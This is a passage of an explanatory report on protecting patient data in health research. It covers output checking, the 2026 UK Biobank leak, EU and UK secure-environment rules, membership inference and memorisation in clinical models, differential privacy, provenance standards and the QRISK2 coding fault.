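The checker keeps copies because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal information about a patient when compared. Suppose a researcher asks to release a table showing that 12 adults at one GP practice had a mental health crisis last year. The platform bars counts below 10, so the table passes. A month later, a colleague asks to release the same count for patients aged 19 and over. That count is 11, so it also passes. But the practice has only one 18-year-old patient. Anyone who subtracts 11 from 12 learns that this patient had a crisis, and a classmate or a receptionist may know who that is.

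Statisticians call this differencing. A checker who looks at each table separately will miss it, so somebody has to compare new requests with earlier releases, including other teams' releases.

Rounding counts to the nearest five prevents some of these disclosures but not all. Counts of 12 and 11 both become 10, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, the platform would publish 15 and 10. A reader who knows that the groups differ by one person could then work out that the true counts must be 13 and 12, and that the extra person had a crisis. A safer rule is to fix the age bands in advance, so that nobody can define a group that isolates one patient.

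Checking outputs takes skilled staff. In secure data environments, these checks have so far been manual, according to a tender notice from UK Biobank. UK Biobank wants software that can recognise both individual records and other details that could identify a participant. Software can apply a minimum count quickly and consistently, but it will have difficulty detecting that a practice has only one 18-year-old.

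### Three designs

The remote workspace gives model builders the most flexibility. Researchers can see the actual records, so they may notice that one clinic enters every appointment twice or that a symptom field has been blank since a software upgrade. This arrangement also requires the most trust in researchers, because the platform can block downloads but cannot prevent someone from photographing the screen.

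OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed with partners during the Covid-19 pandemic, gives researchers little direct access to patient records. It works on English GP records inside the data centres of the companies that supply GP software. A researcher specifies the data needed, and the software generates dummy records with the same structure but invented values. The researcher writes and tests code on these. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and staff check the summary results before releasing them. The platform also publishes a log of which code each project ran and when.

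Having researchers develop their code on dummy records makes it much harder to browse or steal individual records, and outsiders can compare a project's code with its stated purpose. It also slows development. Dummy records contain no real mistakes, so a researcher may discover problems such as duplicated appointments only when the results look strange. A crisis model that relies on clinical notes is especially hard to build this way, because invented notes would be a poor test of software that has to recognise denied symptoms and family history.

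Federated learning deals with a different obstacle, namely hospitals that are unwilling or unable to pool their records. A coordinator sends the same starting model to each hospital. Each one trains it on its own patients and returns only the changed numbers inside the model. Suppose one hospital has 3,000 patients and arrives at a weight of 0.4 for missed appointments, while another has 1,000 patients and arrives at 0.8. The coordinator averages the weights in proportion to the number of patients:

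(3,000 × 0.4 + 1,000 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 0.5

The coordinator sends 0.5 back to both hospitals, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. No patient record leaves either hospital, but the updates are calculated from those records and can reveal something about them. The hospitals must also define their data fields the same way. If one counts cancelled appointments as missed and the other does not, the average combines updates based on different definitions, and no single person can see both sets of records to spot the mismatch.

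| Design | What moves | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Remote workspace | Researchers' commands go in and checked results come out | Researchers who see records, and the output checkers |
| OpenSAFELY | Code goes in and checked results come out | The platform's operators, the companies hosting the records and the output checkers |
| Federated learning | Model updates travel between hospitals and a coordinator | Every hospital to prepare its data properly, and the coordinator not to exploit the updates |

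heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force* reports that the European Health Data Space Regulation endorses taking questions to the data instead of transferring the data. All three designs can satisfy that principle. For a model based on free text, a remote workspace is probably still the practical choice, so the quality of its output checks is critical.

### The UK Biobank leak

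UK Biobank's platform had no such check when participants' data appeared for sale in April 2026. An oversight committee investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's findings in June.

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let approved teams download pseudonymised data to their own computers. In 2024 it moved nearly all new access to a cloud platform and marked its data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download the results of their analyses, and neither staff nor software checked them for individual records. A researcher could therefore alter a data file, label it as results and take it out, which the committee believes is what happened.

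On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings there. Most offered help with analysis or already public summary statistics, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One seller advertised tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, with coded diagnoses. The lead researcher at one Chinese hospital said a postgraduate from outside the approved project had used a colleague's login to export the data. At another hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The committee found no clear explanation for the third listing.

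The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* overstated what was taken when it reported that the data included genome sequences. The committee describes only tables, and the platform did not allow anyone to download whole genome sequences. The data did not contain names or addresses. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *500,000 patients' data for sale online after UK Biobank breach*, they could include sex, age, and month and year of birth. An acquaintance might be able to recognise someone from those details and a list of diagnoses.

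Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but there is little evidence for this. The committee acknowledges that its account depends heavily on what the hospitals said, which it had little opportunity to verify. UK Biobank's own contractor also obtained an extract of participants' records connected with one listing.

Several of the Five Safes had failed together. The approved researchers had signed contracts, but people who hadn't were still able to use their accounts. The setting blocked the original files but not altered copies, and there was no safe-outputs control to catch the copies. Pseudonymisation reduced the harm. It also helped investigators, who traced one listing to a project from the participant codes visible in a screenshot.

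Logs did little to help at the time. UK Biobank learned of the sale from an outsider because its own monitoring had missed the listings. It later obtained large audit logs going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs the platform, but these may be incomplete. They would also record anyone using a borrowed login under the account holder's name. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, sensibly concludes from the case that audit logs must be tied to institutions accountable for what happens after access is granted. A platform could, for example, require a hospital to explain any unusually large export within days.

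An investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks of the data through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to The Next Web. The same month, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that safeguards "promised in theory are undermined in practice".

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopping analyses midway, and banned the institutions it had linked to the listings. The committee made nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team, an airlock and audits to confirm that researchers delete older downloads. The audits matter because an airlock cannot retrieve copies already on researchers' computers. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed their withdrawal, or about 1 in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact.

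Reopening UK Biobank's research platform has taken longer than planned. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, chief executive Collins (2026) promised phased access from September, at first with no downloads. Manual output checks would follow later in the year and automated ones by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that uploads will also be controlled and that reopening depends on approval from the public bodies that supply health records. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but those approvals were still outstanding. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing on the staged reopening for 16 December.

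### What the EU and the UK require

An EU environment holding data under a Health Data Space permit will have to close the gaps that UK Biobank left open. Article 73 of the Regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted lets researchers use such data only inside a "secure processing environment", the EU's term for a secure data environment. The main requirements are:

- **Access.** Only people named in the permit may enter. Each must have a unique login and may see only the data that the permit covers.
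- **Handling.** Only a limited number of identifiable, authorised people may load, inspect, change or delete the records. The operator must use up-to-date measures against unauthorised reading, copying and removal.
- **Logs.** The operator must record access and activity for as long as auditors need to verify the processing, and must keep access logs for at least a year.
- **Downloads.** Researchers may take out only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics. The health data access body has to ensure this.
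- **Audit.** The access body must arrange regular audits, including by third parties, and correct any faults.

The one-year minimum for keeping access logs is short for permits that can last ten years. If a stolen dataset surfaced three years after its export, an operator that had kept logs only for the minimum period would no longer have the relevant ones. Operators would be wise to keep logs for the length of the permit and some time afterwards.

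Article 73 does not specify how an operator should detect a shared login or how strict an output check must be. The European Commission must set detailed requirements by 26 March 2027 in implementing acts, which are binding rules that fill in a law's technical detail. It has started with other parts of the Regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) set up the European Health Data Space Board in April. In September the Commission adopted rules for MyHealth@EU, the network for sharing records during care (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU*, 2026).

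That month the Commission also consulted on technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network for secondary use. The Commission's summary, reproduced in Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), covers the infrastructure for cross-border access and a tool that access bodies will use to share information about enforcement. It does not mention detailed security rules for secure processing environments. Platform builders who cannot wait for those rules can consult *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025), from a joint project of European health and research bodies. These specifications are not binding, and the Commission may choose differently.

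In the UK, operators can use the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), a voluntary specification that several of them wrote together. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version had 160 statements about what an environment should do, grouped into 28 capabilities and four pillars: information governance, computing technology, data management and supporting work. Operators score their own environments against these statements in a spreadsheet that SATRE provides. This can help an operator find a missing output check, but it does not give a hospital independent evidence that the operator's answers are true.

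DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* announces a fifth pillar, on federation, for projects that span several trusted research environments. The new version also covers control of AI and machine-learning outputs, according to DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)*. Both additions are useful to model builders, who often need patient data from a second trust for external validation and want to export the trained model.

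NHS accreditation has more force, because a platform that fails to get it may not receive data. UK Biobank expects output checking to earn it certification from the Department of Health and the NHS, which would let it keep offering linked health records and add GP data. In 2025, NHS England and the government agreed with UK Biobank that GP data would not be available on the platform until output checks were in place. The condition did not cover diagnoses already on the platform, so researchers could still analyse those without output checks. Data suppliers would have done better to apply the condition to every record they provided.

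The detailed standard is still being developed. According to UK Biobank, the Department of Health and Social Care was due to issue guidelines for secure data environments soon after June 2026. In July the department published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets expectations for access to genomic data and, as Progress Educational Trust notes, focuses on the Five Safes.

### Moving a model from research into care

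A secure data environment hides patients' identities to protect them during research, so a crisis team could not use a model's scores there to decide whom to phone. The data are also usually a periodic copy and may be weeks old. To use the model in care, the trust therefore needs a second environment, connected to its live record system, where software can read identifiable records and return a score to the right patient's page.

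The model has to leave the research environment through the airlock, along with the code that prepares the data, because the model can't be used properly without that code. The trust then needs a second approval, for live use. It must consider who will respond to a flag at night, what happens if the software fails and whether the tool is a medical device.

Even after approval, the research copy and the live data feed can differ. Suppose a patient leaves hospital on 1 March, but a clerk enters the diagnosis on 20 March and dates it 1 March. In the research copy, the diagnosis would appear to have been available from 1 March. A model tested on that copy might give her a 12% risk on 5 March, above a 10% threshold. The live model would not have the diagnosis then and might give her 6%. The same model would therefore flag her in testing but not in live use. Developers can avoid this error if the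 research copy records when staff entered each item as well as the date it refers to.

Other differences are less obvious. The live system might report a blood result in different units, receive GP records a day late, or run a newer version of the annotation software that handles symptoms a patient denies having differently from the old one.

A trust can find many of these faults by rerunning the model on data from a past day. Staff reconstruct what the live system held at, say, noon on 5 March, run the model on it and compare each patient's score with the one from the research copy. They then investigate any scores that differ. The model is identical in both runs, so any difference must come from the data or the code that prepares them. The researchers cannot do this alone, because someone with the key has to match the pseudonymised patients to the named ones.

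Matching scores would show that the trust had connected the model correctly, but not that the model still predicts well. To check its predictions, the trust has to run it silently on current patients, with a legal basis that covers testing, and wait to see who has a crisis. Mersey Care's research environment could speed up the technical transfer, but the trust would still need to do all of this.

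## Can a trained model reveal who was in its training data?

Before a crisis model leaves the research environment, an output checker has to decide whether the model file discloses anything about a patient. The checker can read every cell of a table and compare it with a minimum count, but a trained model may consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure environments had no mature process for checking models and relied on manual checks that were probably unfit for the purpose.

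A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data in three main ways. First, some kinds of model store patients' records because they cannot make predictions without them. Second, someone may be able to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Third, a model may retain details of a particular record and be able to reproduce them, which is called memorisation.

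### Records stored inside the file

A nearest-neighbour model estimates a patient's risk by finding the most similar past patients and counting how many had a crisis. This requires their records, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records. A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between patients who had a crisis and those who did not. Many SVMs keep the records near that boundary, called support vectors, and compare each new patient with them.

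Staff at PIONEER, a secure data environment for acute care in Birmingham, have found patient data in files that researchers asked to export. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) recreates these cases with invented patients. In one, a small support vector machine was nested several layers deep in a file, and its support vectors contained training data. The values had been rescaled, but the researchers had also asked to export the population averages that could be used to reverse the rescaling. In another case, the researchers wanted only performance results, but Python's standard tool for saving objects had saved the training data with them.

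Staff removed the patient data before the files left. File size was not a reliable sign of the problem, and the software gave no warning. Baragilly and colleagues recommend plain-text exports wherever possible and expert inspection of anything more complex. Inspection can find stored records, but detecting membership inference or memorisation requires testing how the model behaves.

### Membership inference

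An overfitted model tends to be more confident about patients it was trained on. It might give a woman who had a crisis a 97% risk if her record was in the training data, but 60% if it was not. Someone who already had her record could use that difference to guess whether she was included. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that Yeom and colleagues showed that the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data limits how well such guesses can work, and adds that small hospital datasets increase the risk. The drop in the Mersey Care model's AUC on held-out data is therefore a good reason to test the model for leakage, though the drop does not measure how much leakage there is.

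How much a membership test reveals depends on who is being tested. Suppose a test flags 10% of members (people in the training data) and 1% of non-members.

| People tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 members and 500 non-members | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 1,000 members among 100,000 people | 100 | 990 | 9% |

A flagged person is therefore more likely to be a member when the test covers a short list than when it covers a whole city. This matters most for rare diagnoses. If a hospital trained a model only on people with Huntington's disease, everyone in its training data has the disease. Even in the larger group, a flag raises a person's probability of being a member from 1% to 9%, and someone who knows that a neighbour attends the neurology clinic can start with a much shorter list. Membership of a crisis model's training data would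 similarly reveal that a person had depression and was a patient of the trust.

The test in this example has an AUC of only about 0.55 when it gives yes-or-no answers, so a privacy report that gave only the AUC would make the test look almost harmless. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) criticises reliance on such averages because checkers need to know the risk to individual patients.

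### Tests on models trained on patient records

The newest tests examine EHR foundation models, which are large models that learn from many patient histories and can be adapted to different tasks. Many of these models, including Foresight, predict the next event in a record. Memorisation is hard to measure in them because an accurate prediction can come from a memorised record or from a general medical pattern. For example, a model that predicts diabetes after an insulin prescription may have learned only that the two usually occur together.

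Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, 2025) devised six tests and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified American hospital records. They removed sensitive diagnoses from the prompts and flagged a patient if the model produced the diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. They flagged no patients when the prompt contained only the patient's age, but flagged 202 for a mental health condition when it contained the first 50 codes in each record. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

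Many of these predictions could be sound clinical inference. A harder case was a 48-year-old whose prompt included a history of falls and little else. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers investigate such cases by changing an identifying detail, such as age, and running the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized one patient's record. In the two examples they discuss in detail, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. Their membership test also found no statistically significant difference between training patients and others.

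Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared its behaviour on those patients and held-out ones. The model was at most 0.7 percentage points better at reconstructing a stretch of a training patient's record than a held-out patient's. The team also prompted the model with records from 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients who had a depression diagnosis, using just enough of each record to be unique to the patient. At its best stage of training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. These results show no sign of leakage, but they do not rule out memorisation, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis often came late in the record.

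Their most informative test used a separate model and added a randomly chosen A or B to the end of each patient's record. Clinical knowledge cannot help a model predict this label, so any success above chance must come from memorisation. The AUC for predicting the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out patients. When the team deliberately overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients, the AUC for training patients reached 1.000. The large model had therefore memorised weakly, while the overfitted one had memorised almost everything. A trust that trains a large neural network on a few thousand patients should not assume that the reassuring result applies to its own model.

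Models trained on free text have produced much worse results. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to adapt language models for diagnosing disease. Across 10,000 outputs, one model reproduced 3,192 identifying details from the records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The team had left identifiers in the records to measure this, and a model trained on pseudonymised notes would have fewer to reproduce. But a manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped with the records found 30 identifiers the detection software had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships.

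Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked, to avoid overfitting, would not have prevented the model from reproducing patients' notes. Copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the training data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Checks before release

Using a simpler model can reduce what it reveals about individual patients. A decision tree sorts patients into small groups, called leaves, and bases its predictions on the outcomes in each leaf. The default settings in common software allow a leaf to contain one patient. If that patient had a crisis, the tree predicts a crisis for everyone who matches her, so the prediction is in effect her record. If each leaf must contain at least 20 patients, the prediction is an average of their outcomes.

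SACRO-ML, the free software that Smith and colleagues describe, warns researchers about such settings before they train a model. After training, it runs simulated attacks and writes a report for the output checker. One attack measures whether the model helps someone fill in a missing detail, such as whether a patient smokes. Any useful model will allow some correct guesses, so the software compares the attack's success rate for training patients with its rate for other patients. If the attack succeeds for 12% of training patients and 10% of the others, the ratio is 1.2, and a ratio above 1 suggests a leak. Some tests give the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, which is sensible because a platform cannot recall a released model when someone invents a better attack.

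Simulated attacks need records that the researchers have not used. GRAIMATTER, a UK project that drew up recommendations in 2022 for releasing models, therefore advised platforms to set some data aside before a project starts. It also recommended checking the model file's type and size and reading the code that produced it. The Birmingham cases show why checking the size alone is not enough.

This work takes expertise that many platforms lack. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking these models "very much a specialist activity". *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer framework that could help platforms decide where to use the limited expertise they have. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, and assigns each of its 28 statements to a role,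 such as researcher or platform operator.

If a model fails the checks, the platform can keep it on a secure server and let outside users submit queries. These users cannot open the model file to extract stored records, and the operator can limit and log their queries. However, query-only access does not prevent every leak, and Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for this kind of access. A hospital using the service would also have to send its patients' data to the server, and that transfer needs its own legal basis and security.

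Another option is to share a substitute model. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* describes training a "teacher" model on identifiable records, then training a "student" model to imitate its answers, so that cancer centres can exchange the student. The paper also warns that the method could be riskier for tasks such as generating text, where the answers themselves may contain identifying details.

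### Differential privacy

Simulated attacks can only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what any attack could learn about one patient. In the standard definition, which Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) set out in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results A,

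Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one entry. The formula limits the factor by which adding or removing that entry can change the probability of any result. Epsilon (ε) sets this factor, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit, often about one divided by the size of the dataset.

The membership test above shows what epsilon (ε) means in practice. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.7. Ignoring δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can then flag at most about 2.7% of members, so the test above, which flagged 10% of members, would be impossible. Among 500 members and 500 non-members, at most 73% of the flags would be correct, compared with 91% for the test above. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the formula no longer rules out an almost perfect test.

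Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, the software works out how each patient's data should adjust the model and applies the average adjustment. In private training, it caps the size of each patient's adjustment, then averages the adjustments and adds random noise. The cap limits each patient's effect on the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

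The guarantee also depends on what counts as one entry. A patient's record may contain hundreds of entries, so a guarantee that covers a single blood test does not protect the patient. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes protection for all of a patient's records from protection for a whole institution, which usually reduces accuracy more.

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies widely. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that models often kept their accuracy on well-structured imaging tasks, but strict privacy often caused severe losses on other tasks. A later version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, lists an EHR study in which the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.66 at an epsilon of 1 and to 0.68 at the looser setting of 10. In a study of other tabular data, the AUC fell from about 0.98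 to 0.70 at an epsilon of 1 but was 0.92 at 10.

Larger datasets can tolerate more noise. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* examined asthma attacks among UK Biobank participants. In the main analysis, the AUC did not decline until epsilon fell to 0.25. In a matched analysis, it shifted at an epsilon of 1, possibly because the sample was smaller. Private training also takes more computing, and it took 4.1 times as long in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025).

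Differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Suppose 40 patients from one minority community show a warning sign that is rare in everyone else. The cap limits how strongly those 40 can influence the model, and the noise is as large as it would be for a pattern shared by 4,000, so the model may never learn the sign. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that accuracy fell below 5% for many of the subpopulations it tested. The gaps between groups sometimes narrowed, but often only because the model had become worse for everyone. Small groups also need the protection most, because their members are the easiest to identify. A developer who uses differential privacy should report the model's accuracy for each group alongside epsilon.

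### When is a model personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to a model file if the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed when models are anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case, as Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

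According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by querying it. Slides from the EDPB (2025) list the evidence that authorities can consider, including how the developer selected and minimised the data, the training method, audits, documentation, and resistance to attacks such as membership inference. A SACRO-ML report or a stated epsilon can therefore also serve as legal evidence, although the slides do not give a passing score.

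The Opinion excludes special category data, which includes health data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Developers can still use its test for anonymity as a guide, but the Opinion does not settle how the Article 9 exceptions apply to a model that fails the test. If the reasoning in the SRB ruling of September 2025 extends to models, the same model could be personal data for the hospital that holds the training records but not for a company with no realistic way to identify anyone. That case concerned written comments, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone. In the UK, Smith and colleagues say that the Information Commissioner's Office recognises the risk but offers general advice instead of practical tools.

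A hospital that sends another hospital a model containing personal data is disclosing patients' data, so it needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception. Researchers working under a Health Data Space permit would have to keep a model in the secure environment unless they could show it was anonymous. A contract can forbid recipients from trying to identify patients, but *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* casts doubt on whether repositories have the capacity or legal tools to enforce such terms.

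If a patient has a right to erasure and a trained model contains her data, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her, because deleting her row from the training set leaves the model unchanged. "Unlearning" methods try to remove a patient's influence without full retraining. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* compared several of them with retraining, using a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After retraining without 1% of patients, a membership test on the deleted patients had an AUC of 0.504, which is close to chance. After the study's own unlearning method, it was 0.617, so traces remained. With 10% of patients removed, the traces had almost gone, but the model's AUC for predicting death was 0.811, compared with 0.847 after retraining. A trust that expects deletion requests should therefore keep the data and code it would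 need to retrain.

Before deployment, a hospital should ask the developer for evidence that the model is anonymous and was trained lawfully. Under the Opinion, a deployer should make its own reasonable checks on whether the developer used personal data unlawfully. In serious cases, authorities can order the erasure of a model. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make later use unlawful. The GDPR still applies whenever staff run the model on a patient, because the patient's record and score are personal data.

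### Is the risk overstated for ordinary risk scores?

Many risk scores are much simpler than the models in these studies. A regression with 20 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 patients, has almost no room to store an individual's record. Someone attempting membership inference usually needs much of the person's record already. Real attacks also seem to be rare. GRAIMATTER's literature search in 2022 found no example of a data breach from a trained model, and the people who took UK Biobank's data exported the tables. In *HIV-PrivFed*, a membership test on a model of HIV risk had an AUC of 0.498 without any privacy protection. Adding noise to such a model could worsen predictions for patients in order to prevent an attack that may never happen.

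These are good arguments against requiring differential privacy for every score, but they do not justify skipping the checks. An attack that performs close to chance on average may still easily identify a few patients, and those patients may have the rarest conditions. The Birmingham files would have disclosed records without any sophisticated attack, because the researchers had accidentally left patient data in them. A small regression trained on a large population may need only a quick inspection, a standard attack test and export as a plain list of coefficients. But a trust should treat a language model trained on clinical notes as personal data unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

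The Mersey Care model falls between these cases. It returns a probability, so it cannot reproduce a patient's note. But it is a neural network with 1,000 features, trained on one trust's patients, and it performs noticeably better on its training data than on new patients. Before releasing it, the trust should run simulated attacks and check the results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. If the attacks succeeded, the trust could retrain the model with fewer features or allow access only through queries.

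## How can a developer show where the data came from and what they mean?

A crisis model that reveals nothing about its training patients can still mislead clinicians if someone mapped a code wrongly or chose a poor outcome to predict. Others can find such mistakes only if the developer recorded the data's provenance at each step between the clinic and the training data. For most models built on patient records, these steps are the clinical event, entry, code, extract, transformation, label and training split.

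### From a home visit to a training row

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether the woman with depression will have a crisis in the 28 days after 10 March. One of the model's features, or inputs, is the number of notes from the previous 90 days that report suicidal thoughts.

| Step | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical event | On 3 March the nurse asks about suicidal thoughts, and the woman denies having any | Date, setting and the nurse's role |
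| Entry | The nurse types the note on 4 March | Author, time of entry and any template used |
| Code | Annotation software matches the phrase to the concept "suicidal thoughts" and marks it as denied | Versions of the software and the medical vocabulary |
| Extract | On 1 June an engineer copies the records of adults with depression into the research environment | Query, filters, opt-outs applied and pseudonymisation method |
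| Transformation | A script counts the notes that report suicidal thoughts and returns 0 | Script version and its treatment of missing notes |
| Label | A rule finds that a crisis team accepted her on 21 March and marks the row "crisis" | Rule version and the tables it searched |
| Training split | The developer puts all her rows in the training set | Whether the split was by patient or by note, and the random seed |

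For every step, the record should also give the time and name the person or program responsible. If a software update made the annotation tool misread the woman's denial, her count would change from 0 to 1. A developer who had recorded the tool's version could quickly find the affected rows without annotating all the notes again to look for differences.

Even a correct value can be ambiguous. This woman's 0 means that a nurse asked and she said no. A man nobody visited in those 90 days also gets a 0, although nobody knows whether he had suicidal thoughts. The developer should document whether the script distinguishes these cases.

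Developers need to take the same care with the label. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*, describe a tool built with records from six NHS trusts. They defined a crisis as admission to a psychiatric hospital or acceptance by a community crisis service within 28 days. This rule measures how services responded as well as how ill the patient was. If a crisis team with no capacity turns a patient away and she gets through the 28 days with her family's help, the rule counts her as having had no crisis.

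Labels also determine which results a hospital can compare. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.797 for predicting crises over 28 days, close to the 0.810 that Msosa and colleagues obtained at Mersey Care. These AUCs show that the two models are similarly good only if both teams counted the same kinds of event in similar patients.

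The last step can inflate a model's results. If the developer had split the data by note, the woman's February note could have gone into the training set and her March note into the test set. The model might then have done well on the March note because it resembled the February one.

### PROV, FHIR and dataset versions

Keeping this record in a standard format rather than a spreadsheet lets another organisation's software read it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general provenance format called PROV in 2013. It describes provenance with three kinds of thing. An entity is something that exists, such as a note or a dataset. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as an annotation run. An agent is the responsible person, organisation or piece of software.

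PROV links these with a small set of relations. The annotation run *used* the note and *generated* the coded entry, and it was *associated with* the engineer who started it. Someone can follow the links backwards from a training set to the notes it came from, or forwards, for example from a faulty code mapping to every dataset and model that depended on it.

FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, divides a record into units called resources, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Its Provenance resource, which draws on PROV, points to the resource it describes and can record who created or changed that resource, when, in what role and from what source. A Provenance resource can also include a digital signature. FHIR therefore suits the early steps, when data are still in clinical systems, and PROV suits the later ones, when scripts turn the data into features and labels.

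Neither standard specifies how detailed a provenance record must be. A hospital could produce a valid FHIR Provenance resource that named only "the trust" as the agent, which would not help anyone identify the software that had misread a note.

A provenance record is also much less useful if the data it refers to have changed. Staff correct diagnoses and enter old events late, so a query run in June can return different rows in September. Dataset versioning freezes each extract and gives it a number and a hash, which is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash, so an auditor can confirm that a dataset is the one the developer used.

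However, frozen copies keep the records of people who later opt out or ask for deletion. If the developer has to remove someone's records, the old version is no longer complete, and nobody can exactly reproduce a model trained on it. The developer should then issue a new version and record why it changed, without naming the patient.

### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The company ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a record system that many English GP practices use. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said the tool had lacked some clinical codes before integration. Errors then arose when QRISK2's Read 2 codes were translated into CTV3, the coding system in SystmOne. The calculator could therefore misread a patient's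 history even when the GP had recorded it correctly.

TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients across 2,600 practices, or about 100 per practice, with some scores dating back to 2009. According to NHS England's letter to practices, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, the fault arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when practices used the scores to search for patients. The mapping errors did not affect the score if a GP cleared the form and typed in the details, and they did not affect the online version of QRISK2.

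The letter says TPP identified the errors in April 2016 but not what led the company to look. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months. TPP sent practices lists of affected patients on 29 April, at first covering only scores since October 2015. It disabled the calculator in May on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK.

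The MHRA (2016) confirmed in June that TPP had fixed the fault. It said scores might have been too high or too low, but the overall risk to the affected patients was low. Most of the errors seem to have been small, and they mattered most near a treatment threshold. Official guidance recommended offering statins to people whose risk exceeded 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so a patient with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might not have been offered a statin.

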